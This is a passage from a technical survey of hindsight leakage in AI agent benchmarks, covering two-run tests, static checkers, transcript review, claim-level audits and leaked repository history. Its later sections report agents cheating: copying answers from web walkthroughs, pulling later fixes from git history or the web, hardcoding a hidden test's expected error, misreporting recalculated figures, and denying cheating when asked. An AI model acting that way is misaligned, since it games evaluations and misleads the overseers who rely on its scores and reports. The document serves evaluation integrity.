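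The hardest objection to answer in practice is that an altered file may differ from the original in more than its content. It may be longer, have a newer modification date or appear elsewhere in search results. In git, each commit's identifier depends on its own content and on the commits before it, so altering one fix changes its identifier and those of all commits built on it. An agent could react to any of these differences without reading the fix.

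Tschantz and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example from medicine. If researchers handle mice more often to give them a drug, the handling may cause an effect that looks like the drug's, so they should treat both groups alike. Likewise, an evaluator should create both copies with the same program, including the one that keeps the original fix, and match their file sizes and dates as closely as possible. A third copy, which the program rewrites without changing any content, shows whether the rewriting itself has an effect. If agents behave differently in this copy than in the untouched original, the evaluator has to repair the procedure before using it.

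The length of a fix can even change how much of the past the agent sees. Suppose a tool displays only the first 10,000 characters of a search result, with newer files at the top. A longer fix in one copy would push some older text beyond the limit. The agent would then see a different admissible past in each run, and a difference in its actions could come from the missing text. The benchmark would still have a fault, because the future affects what the agent sees, even if the agent did not use the fix.

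### When the evaluator cannot alter the future

On the live web, an evaluator can't rewrite every page from after t. *FINCosmos* instead uses programs to check dates. The agents must find their own financial data and build a backtest that uses nothing from after a cutoff. A single row dated after the cutoff is enough to fail the check. Every simulated trade must also come on a later date than the signal that triggered it. Of 120 sessions with four coding agents, the data stayed within the cutoff in 55, and the trades met the date condition in 63.

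Such checks need only one run, but they detect only leaks that show up in the dates. An agent that remembers which shares rose could choose a strategy that buys them and still produce a backtest in which every date is correct.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reverse the two-run test in *Profit Mirage*. They changed the evidence that five trading agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, were allowed to use, such as prices, earnings reports and technical indicators, and counted how often the predictions stayed the same. Between 69% and 82% did not change, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents were reciting memorised outcomes.

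This method can be applied to information in the model's weights, but the results are harder to interpret. An agent that always buys would keep 100% of its predictions without knowing anything about the future. Some of the changes may also have been too small to justify a different prediction. The admissible past also differs between the two runs, so the non-anticipativity constraint allows the agent's predictions to change or stay the same.

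## What a pass and a failure prove

If a deterministic program fails a two-run test, the two runs prove a leak, because the program acted differently when only the future had changed. Later passes cannot overturn that proof. A pass means only that the evaluator found no difference for the futures and decision times tried.

Suppose a trading program reads tomorrow's price and buys today if that price is above 100. If an evaluator changes tomorrow's price from 120 to 130, the program still buys, so it passes the test. Changing the price to 90 would reveal the leak. If the program reads tomorrow's price only on Fridays, the evaluator also has to test it on a Friday.

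When an agent samples, only a difference in output frequencies counts as evidence of leakage. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) points out that a program can break the simple two-run rule just by making arbitrary choices.

Passing many tests limits how common a leak can be. If a deterministic program passes on 300 randomly drawn pairs of futures, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail on at most 1% of such pairs, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. This bound applies only to futures drawn in the same way. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and Spector-Zabusky, 2014) used randomly generated programs to test designs for machines that control the flow of information. It quickly found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs, but only with sophisticated methods of generating the programs. The alternative futures in a two-run test must be generated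 with similar care.

Cao and colleagues build this asymmetry into their benchmark's grading, where the record of an agent's tool calls can make a check fail but never make it pass.

### Why no procedure can settle every case

Fonseca proves that better testing cannot close this gap in general. The proof concerns pipelines in which data values can affect when a datum becomes available. For example, a firm might publish its results a week early if its profit has fallen sharply. Freedom from look-ahead is undecidable for these pipelines, so no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every such pipeline, whether it has look-ahead.

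The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this for every program. Fonseca's idea is to turn any program M into a pipeline that leaks exactly if M stops:

1. The pipeline runs M one step per day. On day t it can therefore tell whether M has stopped within t steps, without using any future information.
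2. The pipeline also contains a price that becomes public on day t + 1.
3. If M has stopped by day t, the pipeline labels this price as available on day t. Otherwise the label remains t + 1.
4. The decision on day t uses the price only if the label is t or earlier.

If program M stops on day 50, that day's decision depends on a price from day 51, so the pipeline leaks. If M never stops, no decision ever uses a future price. A procedure that recognised every leak-free pipeline would also recognise every program that never stops, which no procedure can do.

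A leak is easier to confirm than the absence of one. A computer can check decision times and pairs of inputs one by one, and this search will eventually find a leak if there is one but will never end if there isn't.

The theorem still allows a proof that a particular pipeline is clean. For instance, a pipeline that ignores all its inputs can't leak. An evaluator could also test a deterministic program exhaustively if there were only finitely many decision times and possible futures. But twenty later documents with two versions each already make 2^20 possible futures, more than a million.

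### Checking a pipeline without running it

Fonseca's alternative is a static checker, which examines how a pipeline is built without running it. It covers pipelines whose availability times do not depend on data values. For each value, the checker works out the latest availability time of anything that influenced it. Raw data keep their own availability times, and a calculated result takes the latest time among its inputs. If the pipeline reads an archive as it stood on a certain date, the result takes that date as its availability time. The checker accepts a decision made at time t only if its latest availability time is no later than t.

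Suppose a program has to trade on 10 June. It divides an analyst's forecast by a share price, then backdates the result.

| Step | Date on the label | Latest availability of anything used |
|---|---|---|
| Read the closing price of 9 June | 9 June | 9 June |
| Read a forecast published on 12 June | 12 June | 12 June |
| Divide the forecast by the price | 12 June | 12 June |
| Relabel the result | 10 June | 12 June |

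A simple check that compares the label with the decision date accepts the result, because both are 10 June. The static checker rejects it, because relabelling a value does not change the data used to compute it. Such relabelling can happen by accident. A programmer who combines weekly and daily data has to assign each weekly figure to a trading day, and can easily choose a day before the figure was published.

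The same label can also cause a false pass in a two-run test. If the evaluator uses labels to decide which data belong to the future, the relabelled value stays the same in both runs.

Some benchmarks rely on label checks. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for agents that manage share portfolios, passes all data through a gate that compares each item's timestamp with the decision date. It also has a two-run probe that measures how much an agent's portfolio changes, but the published experiments do not use it. Its records are linked by a chain of hashes (short codes calculated from the records' contents), which reveals inconsistent edits. An intact chain shows that the record of what the agent received is consistent, but not that the agent was entitled to receive it.

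*AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the static idea to language models that search for trading signals. In an earlier version of the system, one model wrote code and another reviewed it for look-ahead. The first model proposed dividing the volume traded so far that day by a daily volume. The reviewer approved this, but the code used the current day's total, which includes trades that had not happened yet. If 2 million shares have traded by noon and 5 million by the close, the ratio at noon is 0.4, but nobody could calculate it then because the 5 million is not known until the close.

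Guo and colleagues noticed the leak because the signal predicted returns far better than comparable signals did, and a manual audit revealed the cause. They now let the model combine only a fixed set of operations, none of which uses data from after the current time. Any combination of these operations also uses no later data, so the model cannot write the faulty ratio.

### What the checker cannot decide

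Excluding value-dependent availability times does not make freedom from look-ahead itself decidable, although Fonseca presents them as the boundary between undecidable and decidable cases. In the halting construction, the pipeline could leave every label correct and still leak if and only if M stops, by calculating "tomorrow's price if M has stopped, otherwise 0".

The static checker always gives an answer because it decides a stricter condition. It ignores what a calculation does with its inputs, so it rejects this pipeline whether or not M stops. It also rejects a pipeline that subtracts tomorrow's price from itself, although the result is always zero. Fonseca proves that no reliable checker can be more permissive while treating calculations as black boxes, because for every pipeline the static checker rejects, some other calculation with the same inputs would leak.

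Fonseca compared the checker with two other methods on 53 constructed pipelines, 33 leaking and 20 clean. The first method was a two-run test at sampled decision times. The second, window comparison, runs a pipeline on shifted stretches of data and compares the outputs.

| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | Clean pipelines wrongly rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
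| Window comparison | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca built the collection to be hard, so these are not error rates to expect in practice. Some pipelines leaked only between the moments the two-run test sampled. Others compared a future value with a threshold that the test's standard change did not cross, or labeled future data as earlier. An evaluator who sampled other moments or made larger changes would have missed a different number of leaking pipelines.

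The 15 wrongly rejected pipelines either cancelled out a future value or passed it to a calculation that ignored it. The other five clean pipelines expressed the availability time as the earlier of t and t + 1. The checker correctly simplified this to t and accepted them.

The proof implies that the checker should catch every leak, so its perfect score on the leaks mainly shows that the software implements the method correctly. Of its 48 rejections, 33 were real leaks, so a rejection proves only that later information has a route to the decision. A difference in the two-run test proves that the information changed the decision.

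### A leak that two runs missed

Fonseca also applied the checker and the two-run test to nine pipelines based on proprietary market data, four clean and five leaking. The checker accepted all the clean pipelines and rejected all the leaking ones. The two-run test found no leak in the clean pipelines and detected four of the five leaks. It missed the leak in a pipeline that used weekly figures before their release. The delay before each release was short, and at the sampled moments the altered data did not change which figure the pipeline selected.

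For example, suppose each week's figure comes out on the following Wednesday morning, but a pipeline already uses it on Monday. Decisions on Monday and Tuesday leak, while those from Wednesday to Friday are legitimate. A test that samples only Thursdays will never find the leak.

Random sampling helps, but a test detects the leak only if the altered figure also changes the decision. If that happens on one in ten of the leaking days, testing a randomly chosen weekday detects the leak with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Ten independent tests would all miss it with probability 0.96^10 ≈ 0.66.

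### How far the proof carries over to agents

The proof that accepted pipelines are clean assumes that each calculation depends only on the inputs the pipeline passes to it, and that the sources give correct availability times. An agent built on a language model usually violates the first assumption, and one with an ordinary search tool can violate both.

A model's response depends on its weights as well as on the text in its context. To satisfy the first assumption, an evaluator could count the weights as another input, available no earlier than the latest training data. If those data run to January 2026, every response has an availability time of January 2026 or later, and the checker rejects every decision in a replay of 2019, whether the model remembers the 2019 bug fix or never encountered it in training. For tasks set after the training cutoff, the weights cause no rejection, provided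 the stated cutoff is correct. The existing checker does not examine weights, and Fonseca leaves including training cutoffs to future work.

Restricting what code a language model may write does not solve this problem either. Guo and colleagues kept the years 2021 to 2025 out of their search for trading models and used them only for the final test. But a language model trained on data from those years could still propose designs that suit them, using only permitted operations.

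The second assumption matters because the checker treats a search of an archive as of 1 June as safe. If the archive contains a page with a May date and text from August, the search can return the August text, and the checker will accept a decision based on it. An evaluator who relies on the same dates to choose which pages to alter will also miss this leak. To find it, the evaluator has to look for the outcome in the text of every page, whatever its date.

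If an agent reads an article and then decides how recent its next search results may be, the date limit depends on data values, and the checker does not cover such pipelines. The harness therefore has to set the limit for every search.

Even with correct dates and harmless weights, it is hard to follow information through a model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that attaches security labels to data and gives a model's response the labels of every message and tool description in its input. This is safe but possibly too strict, as the paper acknowledges. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and says that, for now, one has to assume the output carries all the labels of the input.

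If labels are availability times, a single late document would affect every later response that has it in context. Suppose an agent has to make a forecast on 1 June and reads twenty articles, one of them published on 3 June. The forecast would then count as available only from 3 June, so the checker would reject it, even if the late article is about an unrelated football match.

Some proposals would make the labels less strict. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. In the football example, the harness could regenerate the forecast without the late article, which would give the forecast an acceptable date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.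 These estimates could help an evaluator decide what to investigate, but a low estimate would not prove that the agent met the non-anticipativity constraint.

The static checker is therefore more useful for the harness than for the model. A builder can use it to check the code that prepares files, calculates indicators or reads a dated archive. The two-run test can cover the whole agent because it doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it can only test for leaks of information that the evaluator can alter.

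### Whether the leak changed the score

A proven leak may have little effect on a benchmark's results. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for trading models by breaking one timing rule at a time and keeping everything else the same. The study tested six types of model on US and Chinese shares, with test years from 2016 to 2024. Its main score was the Sharpe ratio after trading costs, which is a strategy's average return divided by the variability of its returns.

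The table gives the results for ridge regression, a simple linear model, forecasting five days ahead. With every rule intact, the model scored 0.68 on US shares and 0.84 on Chinese shares.

| Broken rule | Change in score, US | Change in score, China |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators include data from the next three days | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Trades at the opening price use data from later that day | +21.65 | +26.16 |
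| Indicators are rescaled using data from all years | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links between shares are estimated partly from later returns | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Trades at the closing price use that same closing price | −0.03 | −0.16 |

All five changes give the strategy information it should not have when it trades, but only two inflate the score substantially. The effect also depends on the model. A momentum rule, which ranks shares by their recent returns, gained nothing from the altered indicators because it doesn't use them, but it gained 5.41 on US shares from trading at the opening price with data from later that day.

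Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the two-run test on data from 2024. Changing later prices did not affect the output of the correct pipeline, but it changed the output of the pipeline whose indicators used prices from three days ahead, confirming that this output depended on later prices. To measure the gain, they separately compared scores with and without the broken rule.

Date checks also do not measure how much leakage changed the results. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the simulated user approved 35 sessions, of which 15 used data from after the cutoff or made trades before the signals meant to trigger them. The backtests in those 15 sessions are invalid under the benchmark's rules, but the date checks do not show how much the violations raised the reported returns.

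For a coding benchmark, an evaluator can run the agent with and without the leaking channel and compare the scores. Suppose a two-run test finds that a project's later history changes the agent's submissions in 60 of 500 tasks, and removing this history lowers the number of passes from 300 to 290. If chance and other effects of the removal do not explain the difference, the leak raised the score by two percentage points. In many of the 60 tasks, the agent may have been able to write a working fix without the later history.

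A small change in the total can also result from larger gains and losses that partly cancel. Without the history, the agent might fail 25 tasks it had passed and pass 15 it had failed, so the total would fall by only 10. The gains might occur because the agent no longer copies later code that does not work with the old version of the project. The evaluator should therefore compare results task by task, with repeated runs if the agent samples its outputs.

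## Observing what information reaches an agent

An evaluator can remove or alter a leaking channel only after finding it. The declared information map lists only what the agent is supposed to see, so evaluators reconstruct the actual map by examining the environment, the logs of past runs and the explanations agents give for their answers.

### Reach, exposure and effect

An agent can reach later information if it could obtain that information with its tools. The agent is exposed to the information if it enters the model's context at some step. The information affects the agent if the agent would have acted differently had the information been different. Only an effect is hindsight leakage, but logs are usually better evidence of reach and exposure than of effects.

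Claude Opus 4's search of a project's history, described in the first section, is a case of exposure. The log contains a later change to the tests, so the model must have received it, but we can't determine from the log alone whether the change influenced the repair.

Information can also affect a submission without appearing in the agent's context. For example, an agent might run a command that copies a corrected function from a newer version of a project into the old one without displaying it. The submission then depends on the later fix, though the agent never saw it. There is also no record of the agent receiving the fix if the model remembers it from training.

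### An inventory of the environment

Before a run, an evaluator can list the files, installed packages, network addresses and tools available to the agent. This shows what information the agent could reach, but the evaluator can easily overlook something. In Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to one task in a configuration file that accidentally included it.

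Some information appears only during a run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark whose error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to models that they were being evaluated. Researchers noticed this only later, and it would not have been obvious from a list of files.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each contribute instructions. Even basic settings may be unclear. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It had found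 no clear specification in the benchmark's documentation, and learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published transcripts.

Nobody can make a complete inventory of the live web or of what a model learned in training.

### Tool records and origin labels

Measuring an agent's exposure to information requires a record of every tool call, including the request, the reply and the time. The record should contain the text the model received, which may be shorter than the tool's output if the harness cuts long replies. For live web pages, the evaluator should store the full text as well as the address, since the page may change after the agent reads it. The retrieval time then shows which version the agent saw, but not when the information became public.

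A record of replies can still miss a leak. An agent could write a script that compares its own repair with the project's later version and prints only "same" or "different". The reply looks harmless, but it lets the agent revise its repair until it matches. Dubois and colleagues note that some logs also record file operations and network requests. Such a log would show that the script had opened the later version.

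Origin labels help trace information after it has entered the system. A label might record the address a document came from, the search that found it and the date someone saved it. If the harness keeps labels attached when programs copy or combine data, an evaluator can work backwards from a suspicious number to its source. Finding labelled text in the context establishes that the model was exposed to it, but not that it had an effect, because the model may have ignored it.

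### Transcript review

A transcript shows what an agent looked for, what it received and what it did next. Reviewing it can therefore establish that the agent received particular information, and sometimes provides strong evidence that the information affected its behavior.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for its late 2025 review. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models received each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and examples of what to flag and ignore. Each reviewer rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

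On Cybench, the review found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with an answer or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, it found two cases in which o3 solved a task using a newer version of the code that it had looked up. CAISI had run five models once on each of 498 tasks, so these were 2 of 2,490 logs. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the review, report such successes in at least 0.3% of logs for Cybench and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

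The evidence that the information affected the result is stronger for Cybench, where the answer is a secret string. In one transcript, GPT-5 searched an online walkthrough for text in the right format, found a match and submitted it in its next turn, so it almost certainly copied the answer. In the SWE-bench cases, o3 might have fixed the bugs without the newer code.

CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts, so the counts are not a fair ranking of models. It also warns that its tool may have missed cases. Human checks removed false alarms but could not recover cases the reviewer models had overlooked. Reading a random sample of the remaining logs helps little if missed cases are rare. If one in 1,000 of them contains a missed case, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). It takes less work to add some logs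 with known leaks and count how many the reviewer models find.

CAISI has since contributed to the methods paper by Dubois and colleagues, which also involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. In one example from that paper, agents refused to continue with hacking tasks. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. Keyword searches for leaks have a similar weakness, because an agent can open a later file with the same command it uses for any other file.

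CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidelines until 31 March 2026. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Reviewer models still need supervision. AISI's *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that turns a long transcript into an interactive report. AISI cautions that a language model's judgements about a transcript can be wrong or misleading, so people should check the passages they are based on.

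### Removing or altering one channel

To establish an effect, an evaluator has to change something, as in the two-run test. Removing a channel is often easier than altering its contents, but the result is harder to interpret because most channels also carry legitimate information.

In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mainly to install software packages. On hacking tasks, they also used it to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. If an evaluator cuts off the internet and the score falls, the cause may be a missing package. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%.

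CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. For hacking tasks, it allows agents to install packages and visit certain approved websites. An evaluator measuring how internet access affects a coding benchmark should install the necessary packages beforehand in both the online and offline versions, so that missing packages cannot explain a difference in results.

### Claim-level auditing

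Forecasting agents usually give a written rationale, which offers another way to estimate the effect of later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* dates each claim in a rationale and estimates how much that claim contributed to the forecast.

A claim that states the outcome or one of its consequences always counts as leaked, while definitions and other timeless facts never do. For the remaining claims, a language model judges whether the stated date is plausible, and the method searches the web if the date is missing or doubtful. It treats a vague date as the latest day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks, but it can also flag information that was already public in January.

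The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose an agent has to estimate on 31 May whether a minister will resign in June. Its rationale contains two claims:

- **A:** In May, several newspapers called for the minister to resign.
- **B:** On 12 June, the prime minister interviewed possible successors.

Claim B leaked. To weigh the claims, the auditor asks the model for a new forecast with every possible selection of them.

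| Claims given to the model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only A | 60% |
| Only B | 80% |
| A and B | 85% |

If A comes first, it raises the forecast by 10 percentage points, and B then adds 25. If B comes first, it adds 30 and A then adds 5. A claim's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so A gets (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 and B gets (25 + 30)/2 = 27.5. The two values sum to 35 points, the difference between the forecast without claims and the forecast with both.

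If φ is a claim's Shapley value, the leaked share of the forecast is:

**Leaked share = sum of |φ| over the leaked claims / sum of |φ| over all claims**

In this example, the result is 27.5/35 ≈ 79%, whereas counting claims would give 50%. The method uses absolute values so that claims that push the forecast in opposite directions don't cancel out. Trying every selection of ten claims would require 2^10 = 1,024 forecasts, so the method does this only for rationales with up to eight claims and uses a sample of selections for longer ones.

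In a published example, the language model Qwen3.5-35B had to estimate, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of its seven claims referred to a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which the model dated to late August and a search corrected to 29 September. Another claim stated that the settlement included a fine of $20 million. The leaked share was 46%.

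The example also shows that claims can be sorted wrongly. Its three remaining claims described events in August 2018 but were labelled as timeless definitions, so the method did not check their dates. These events had happened by 1 September, but the same mistake could let a leaked claim through.

The paper compares several ways of producing forecasts with Qwen3.5-35B on 100 US Supreme Court cases, 137 basketball salaries and 100 rankings of five stocks. The stock rankings cover the six months after 1 December 2019, when no one could have known about the COVID-19 pandemic. Each cell in the table gives the score, followed by the average leaked share. Higher scores are better, the maximum is 1, and a random stock ranking would score 0.5 on average.

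| Method | Court cases | Salaries | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later information | 0.815; 11.7% | 0.635; 58.5% | 0.704; 26.0% |
| Also provide search results with a date filter | 0.835; 32.5% | 0.889; 61.7% | 0.724; 73.3% |
| Also check the claims and replace leaked ones | 0.818; 5.9% | 0.695; 12.8% | 0.613; 12.2% |

Telling the model to ignore later information did not prevent leaks, and adding date-filtered search made leakage worse on all three tasks. Checking the claims removed most of the measured leakage. This hardly affected the score on court cases, where older rulings and legal texts already provide good evidence, but it considerably lowered the scores on the other two tasks compared with unchecked search.

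### Whether the rationale shows what moved the forecast

The leaked share is a good measure of hindsight only if the rationale contains the information that produced the forecast. The Shapley calculation does not test this, because it measures how a model responds when given the claims, which may differ from how it arrived at its original forecast.

Suppose the model learned in training that the minister resigned, but its rationale contains only two legitimate claims from May. When the auditor asks for a forecast without any claims, the model gives 90%, and with both claims it gives 94%. The Shapley values divide only the 4 points between these forecasts. Both claims are legitimate, so the leaked share is 0%, even though the model's knowledge of the resignation is the main reason for its high forecast.

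The auditor's prompt tells the model to use only the claims provided, but cannot delete the model's memory. The paper acknowledges that its own method of replacing leaked claims also blocks remembered information without removing it.

Information from a model's training data can also affect which true facts it mentions. If that data included the sharp rise in the vaccine maker Moderna's shares in 2020, the model can rank them first and justify the ranking with accurate statements about the company's research in 2019. Every claim passes the date check even though later information influenced which claims were selected.

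One of the paper's rankings may illustrate this. The model put five healthcare companies in the correct order, with Moderna first, and its rationale had a leaked share of 55.7%. A second version of the method removed the three most explicit leaked claims and the share fell to 30.5%, but the new ranking was wrong only in the order of the last two companies. The paper attributes this remaining accuracy to two leaked claims that survived the check, though the model's unstated memory of the pandemic would explain it just as well.

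Asking the agent directly is not a reliable alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

An agent's stated reasoning can also agree perfectly with its final answer even if something else produced that answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to look for mismatches between the two, which are a reason to distrust the stated reasoning. The tool's instructions forbid it from drawing conclusions about the agent's internal processes.

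An accurate leaked claim in a rationale is strong evidence that the agent had later information, unless it could have guessed the claim. The absence of such claims is much weaker evidence that the agent had no later information. Evaluators can check the tool records for later articles that the agent may have read but not mentioned, but there are no such records for information in the model's weights.

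### Checking what the agent delivers

Cao and colleagues rely less on what an agent writes about its work. In *FINCosmos*, published in November 2026, agents can search the web freely, so they always have access to later data. Programs examine the data, trades and backtests that the agent delivers. Every data series needs a traceable source, such as a web address or the details of a database query, and the programs recalculate the reported returns from the delivered trades.

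These checks found problems that a reader of the conversation would miss. The simulated user approved 35 sessions, all of which failed at least one program check. A language model that judged the conversation and reports would have accepted 17 of them. In 29 of the 35, the agent had not delivered the trades or prices needed to recalculate its returns.

On a sample of 30 sessions, the language model's grades agreed closely with those of two financial experts (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance). It missed the faults because they were not visible in the text it read. In one session, the agent Kimi Code reported a maximum loss of 18.96% from a previous peak and wrote that it had recalculated its figures from the delivered results, but those results contained a loss of 21.91%.

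If a delivered file contains data from after the cutoff, the agent or its code must have obtained later information. A file without such data is weaker evidence that they did not. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their programs cannot prove that every figure is real.

Program checks and claim-level audits miss different kinds of leakage. A program can detect a late data row that the agent never mentions, and a claim-level audit can detect a remembered event that appears in no file. Neither is likely to catch a model that uses its memory without saying so and delivers only properly dated data.

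### A sample declared map

CAISI recommends that benchmark documentation specify what agents can access and which rules they must follow. The table below does this for a hypothetical bug-fixing task with a decision time of 1 March 2019. Its last column lists what the evaluator still can't observe. The two-run test can fill some of these gaps, but not the gap concerning the model's weights.

| Channel | What is allowed | How the evaluator records it | What stays unobserved |
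|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | The bug report as of 1 March 2019, without later comments | The complete prompt and the report's edit history | Instructions that the model's provider adds without disclosing them |
| Project files | Code and history up to 1 March 2019 | A list of all files at the start, plus a log of every file opened | Later material in a file with a misleading date |
| Software packages | Versions published by 1 March 2019, from a local collection | Package versions and installation commands | Later changes that someone added to an old version |
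| Web search | Frozen evidence saved by 1 March 2019 | Each query, the full text returned, its capture date and the retrieval time | Whether a search engine in 2019 would have returned the same pages |
| Other agents | No communication | Logs of network traffic and shared folders | Messages through a route that the logs do not cover |
| Grader | No feedback before submission | The times of submission and grading, and all error messages | Hints in an error message that no reviewer recognises |
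| Model weights | General knowledge, but nothing about the later fix | The model's version and stated training cutoff | Whether the model remembers the fix and uses it |

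## Coding agents with access to repositories and the web

When a coding benchmark uses bugs from public projects, the maintainers have usually published the fix on the web. The fix may also be on the agent's disk, in the version history that comes with the project's code.

### Later history in the repositories

Git, the version-control system that these projects use, stores each saved change as a record called a commit. Setting a project back to an old commit changes the files that an agent sees at first, but it does not delete the later commits, and branches and tags may still lead to them. The fix can be easy to find among them because the task text may quote the bug report's number, which often also appears in the description of the commit that fixed the bug.

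In 2025 a user reported on GitHub that SWE-bench's environments contained later commits. The maintainers' code for hiding such commits had missed some, and they said that only recent models had begun to exploit the gap. SWE-bench then removed later history from its environment images, the stored systems in which agents work, according to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-software company Cursor. A further cleanup followed in early 2026.

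Related benchmarks had the same fault. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the code used to build its environments cleaned only Python projects. In SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other languages, that code removed the link to each project's online copy but left the later commits on disk. SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, 731 of them public, also leaked. Poolside noticed the leak when the score of a model in training rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the same family of models, reports that agents could find answers in all four agent benchmarks it lists, through the commit history or web search.

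Benchmark builders have used two methods to keep agents from seeing later changes in a repository's history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes only the history after the original bug report. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) instead replaces the whole history with a single commit, so the agent sees only the code as it stood at the time. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original history stays in a hidden folder until grading, and warns that stronger models may find ways around this safeguard.

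*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reduces the repository history to a single commit for security bugs, after an agent found a fix by searching the history for the bug report's number. This also removes legitimate information. When an old bug returns, an earlier change to another file may already contain the answer. A programmer at decision time could have read that change, so the non-anticipativity constraint allows the agent to use it.

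### Cursor's study

Cursor built an AI agent to audit 731 trajectories of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, run at the model's highest effort setting, Max. The auditor saw each task and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix. It concluded that the model had done so in 63% of the successful runs.

In 57% of the trajectories, Opus 4.8 found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's local history. Jain does not say whether one trajectory can count in both groups, and gives no error rate for the auditor. A few cases were more blatant. One agent found a web page with a copy of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the official fix. Another obtained hidden tests and wrote the error message they checked for directly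 into its code.

Cursor then repeated the runs in a sealed harness that replaced the repository's history with a single commit until grading. The harness also blocked network access, except to approved package registries, from which programmers install software.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Drop on Pro, in points | Drop on Multilingual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
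| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Cursor published SWE-bench Multilingual results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Sealing the harness moved Composer 2.5 from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. Hindsight thus changed the order of the agents as well as their scores, whereas in the clinical audit by Zhu and colleagues, hindsight in the case texts raised scores but barely changed the order. Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, but 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest, perhaps because an agent that works longer has more opportunities to look for the fix.

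Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, and it promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built from private code, as a better alternative to public benchmarks. However, its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat Composer's open score as reliable.

### Independent measurements

The cleanest independent comparison comes from Amazon. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on SWE-bench Pro with and without the commits made after decision time. Both versions had the same files and the same earlier history, and neither allowed internet access, so removing the later commits took away only information the agents should not have had.

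Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder Next from 57.8% to 43.4%. Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. The other 13 models moved by less than two points, some upwards, which is about what chance would produce.

Gupta and colleagues also counted how often an agent displayed the exact commit with the official fix and then passed the task. GPT-5.4 did so on 5.3% of the tasks, which is more than the 3.3 points it lost. It could therefore probably have solved some of these tasks without seeing the fix. The count is a lower bound on exposure, because an agent can also find the same change in a neighbouring commit or a later release.

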